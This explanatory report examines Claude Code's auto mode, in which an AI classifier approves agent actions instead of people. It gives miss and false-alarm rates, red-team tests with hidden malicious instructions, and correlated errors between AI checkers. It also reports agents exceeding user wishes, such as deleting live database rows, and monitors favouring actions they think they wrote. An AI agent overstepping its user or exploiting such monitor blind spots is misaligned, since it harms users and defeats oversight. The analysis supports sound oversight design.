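Users can reject a plan just to ask for changes, since the button is labeled "No, keep planning", so a rejection doesn't always mean they caught a mistake. Nobody planted errors in these plans, so we don't know what share of errors users catch. But the contrast suggests that people engage more with a decision that comes up rarely and that they have an opinion about. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' advice to present a logical unit of work instead of a string of small steps.

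Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had already bypassed the approval prompts at some point or told the tool to stop asking about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Without an AI check, these users would probably have no check at all.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions that used manual approval with those in auto mode, using data from May and June 2026, before auto mode became the default. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of manual-approval sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto-mode sessions.

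These are percentages of the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, so they are hard to interpret. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. About 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions would then have involved serious harm, and auto mode would look slightly worse. It would look worse whenever the systems flagged its sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3/2.4). Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, but they could well differ, since *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

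The users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill and in the work they did. And if the grading model misses some of the same kinds of harm as the check, auto mode would look safer than it is. The comparison is consistent with the trial but adds little to its evidence.

### Doubts about the trial

Anthropic designed the trial and wrote the rules that the check applies. Its announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how closely they match the categories the check was built to block. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and someone about to delete their own company's database might read more carefully. For both reasons, the gap between people and the AI check could be smaller outside the trial, though neither seems likely to explain all 75 percentage points.

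Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the AI check is better than constant prompts but points out that it still missed 11 per cent. He also wants independent confirmation of how well it resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Anthropic did bring in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which attacked the check with artificial examples. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

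A bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy the arrangement is that the trial gives no false alarm rate. All 1,053 test commands were dangerous, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

### Where to find the false alarms

Anthropic's check works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second examines whatever the first has flagged, reasoning at more length. Anthropic's engineers measured false alarms in an earlier version using 10,000 real actions by the company's staff. They also tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

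| | Safe actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reduces false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 safe actions, but it lets through more than twice the share of actions that should have been stopped. The miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

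An independent test gave much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel stale jobs for a range of tickets when some of the jobs in that range belonged to colleagues. They then judged each of the agent's 253 attempts to change something.

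| | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that reached the AI check | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The other 93 actions were file edits within the project, which auto mode doesn't check, and 51 of those were unsafe. Auto mode blocked 30 per cent of the unsafe actions it checked and 32 per cent of the safe ones, so overall it was no better than chance at telling them apart. It did better when the task was to cancel jobs, blocking 15 of 32 unsafe actions and only 6 of 57 safe ones, than when the task was to restart services, where it blocked 1 of 4 unsafe actions and 13 of 40 safe ones.

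Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rates with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Another Claude model labelled the actions, although a person who relabelled 50 of them agreed on 44. Anthropic has since changed the check, but the weakness Ji and colleagues found resembles one that Anthropic's engineers describe. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

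*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a possible remedy by running auto mode with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the classifier. In 102 tasks, an ordinary-looking command started a tool that deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. Each task also had a safe version, with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Auto mode blocked 3.9 per cent of the safe versions, and 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

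The researchers then ran each command in an isolated environment first and gave the same model a short report of what had changed. Harm fell to 6.9 per cent and blocked twins to 2.0 per cent. On a second set of 682 tasks, the report reduced harm from 14.8 to 10.0 per cent. Without any check, harm was 19.7 per cent, though that was measured in different agent software. The classifier model was the same with and without the report, so the improvement came from better evidence. The bank could also give its AI check a preview of what a proposal would change.

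These results show why the bank can't rely on anyone else's figures. With a catch rate of 89 per cent and a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a check on the bank's 2,000 daily proposals would stop about 18 of the 20 wrong ones, along with about 8 right ones. With the rates from the ambiguous requests, it would stop 6 wrong ones and more than 600 right ones.

### Who decides when an AI checks an AI

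Claude Code's users formally keep the final say, since they can leave auto mode, forbid a command or retry one that the check has blocked. But they no longer see most actions, so real authority over those actions passes to whoever writes the rules and to the model that interprets them.

Anthropic writes the default prohibitions and exceptions, and the fixed instructions that tell the classifier how to judge whether a user has consented. A company can add the code stores and websites it trusts, as well as its own prohibitions and exceptions. Individual developers can add more. Anthropic warns that a developer's personal exception can override a company's ordinary prohibition, so a company that wants a firm limit has to make the prohibition absolute or block the command before it reaches the classifier. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) similarly says that instructions in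 a project file express a preference, while permission rules control the agent, and that only a policy set by the organisation cannot be changed by the user.

The rules are written in ordinary English, so their effect depends largely on how the model interprets them. A user can also add a rule during a conversation. If they type "don't push", the check will block attempts to send changes to the shared code. But the software shortens long conversations to save space, which may remove the user's message and the rule with it.

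An update can change the policy without anyone at the company choosing the change. Auto mode used to block an agent from sending changes directly to a project's default branch, usually the main version that everyone works from. Later versions allow this by default, so a company that relied on the old behaviour and never changed its settings would have lost that protection.

At the bank, whoever writes the rules for an AI check would therefore be deciding about thousands of customers at once. If the rules let the agent refund any payment under 200 euros when the customer's account is "in good standing", someone has to decide what that phrase means. The bank should make a named person responsible for the rules, record every change, and repeat its planted-error test whenever the rules or the model change. Otherwise a reviewer could get the blame for an action she never saw, taken under a rule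 someone else wrote.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

By default, Claude Code's check runs on Claude Sonnet 5, so one Anthropic model reviews another's actions. Models with similar training may miss the same problems, and several studies have measured how often they do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. The study covered more than 350 models, according to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), and on one leaderboard two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, models guessing among them would match only a third of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become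 more capable. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but be less useful as checks on one another.

Using a checker from a different company may help less than expected. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied AI judges that compare answers and found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one. This conflicts with the 2025 result on developers, perhaps because that study mainly used multiple-choice questions. A different type of system may not make independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with a cheaper kind of AI grader, and the language models repeated nearly all of one such grader's confident errors.

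Using different models to review a proposal has some benefit, because their findings overlap less. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two reviews by the same model agreed on 52 per cent of the defects that either found, while reviews by two different models agreed on 37 to 46 per cent. It also helps not to ask a model to judge its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that AI monitors rate the same action more favourably when the context implies that they wrote it, and that the effect is largest for incorrect code and harmful actions.

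The overlap greatly affects how many errors get through. Suppose the bank's first AI check catches 89 per cent of the day's 20 wrong proposals, leaving about 2.2. A second check with the same catch rate and independent mistakes would reduce that to about one every four days. If the second check caught only half of what the first one missed, about one a day would get through. The bank can find out which case is closer to the truth by putting the same planted errors through both checks and filling in a table like the one for the 1,053 testers.

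A second check is more likely to catch mistakes the first one missed if it uses different evidence. For a disputed refund, the first check could use the customer's file and the second only the shop's records.

### What Anthropic still leaves to people

Anthropic recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers depend on. Its engineers concede that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who already checks every action carefully. By default, the agent can't approve its own code changes.

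Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed for Anthropic keep more decisions for themselves. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, looks over the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before sending them. One at Gusto, a business software company, verifies each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The actions they want a person to check are mostly hard to undo or affect someone who never agreed to deal with an agent. At the bank, the 6,000-euro transfer and the repayment plan would be among them.

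People missed 86 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial, which casts some doubt on this division of labour. It makes sense only if people review better when they have a few important decisions to make instead of a hundred trivial ones. That is plausible, given how often users send back plans, but the trial didn't test it, or how well people judge the actions that return to them after repeated blocks. Approving an action at that point switches auto mode back on, so users who want to get on with the work have a reason to approve it.

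The bank should therefore plant errors both among the proposals that its AI check passes to reviewers and among those that the check handles alone. If reviewers approve nearly everything that reaches them, the bank is still relying on the AI check for its hardest cases.
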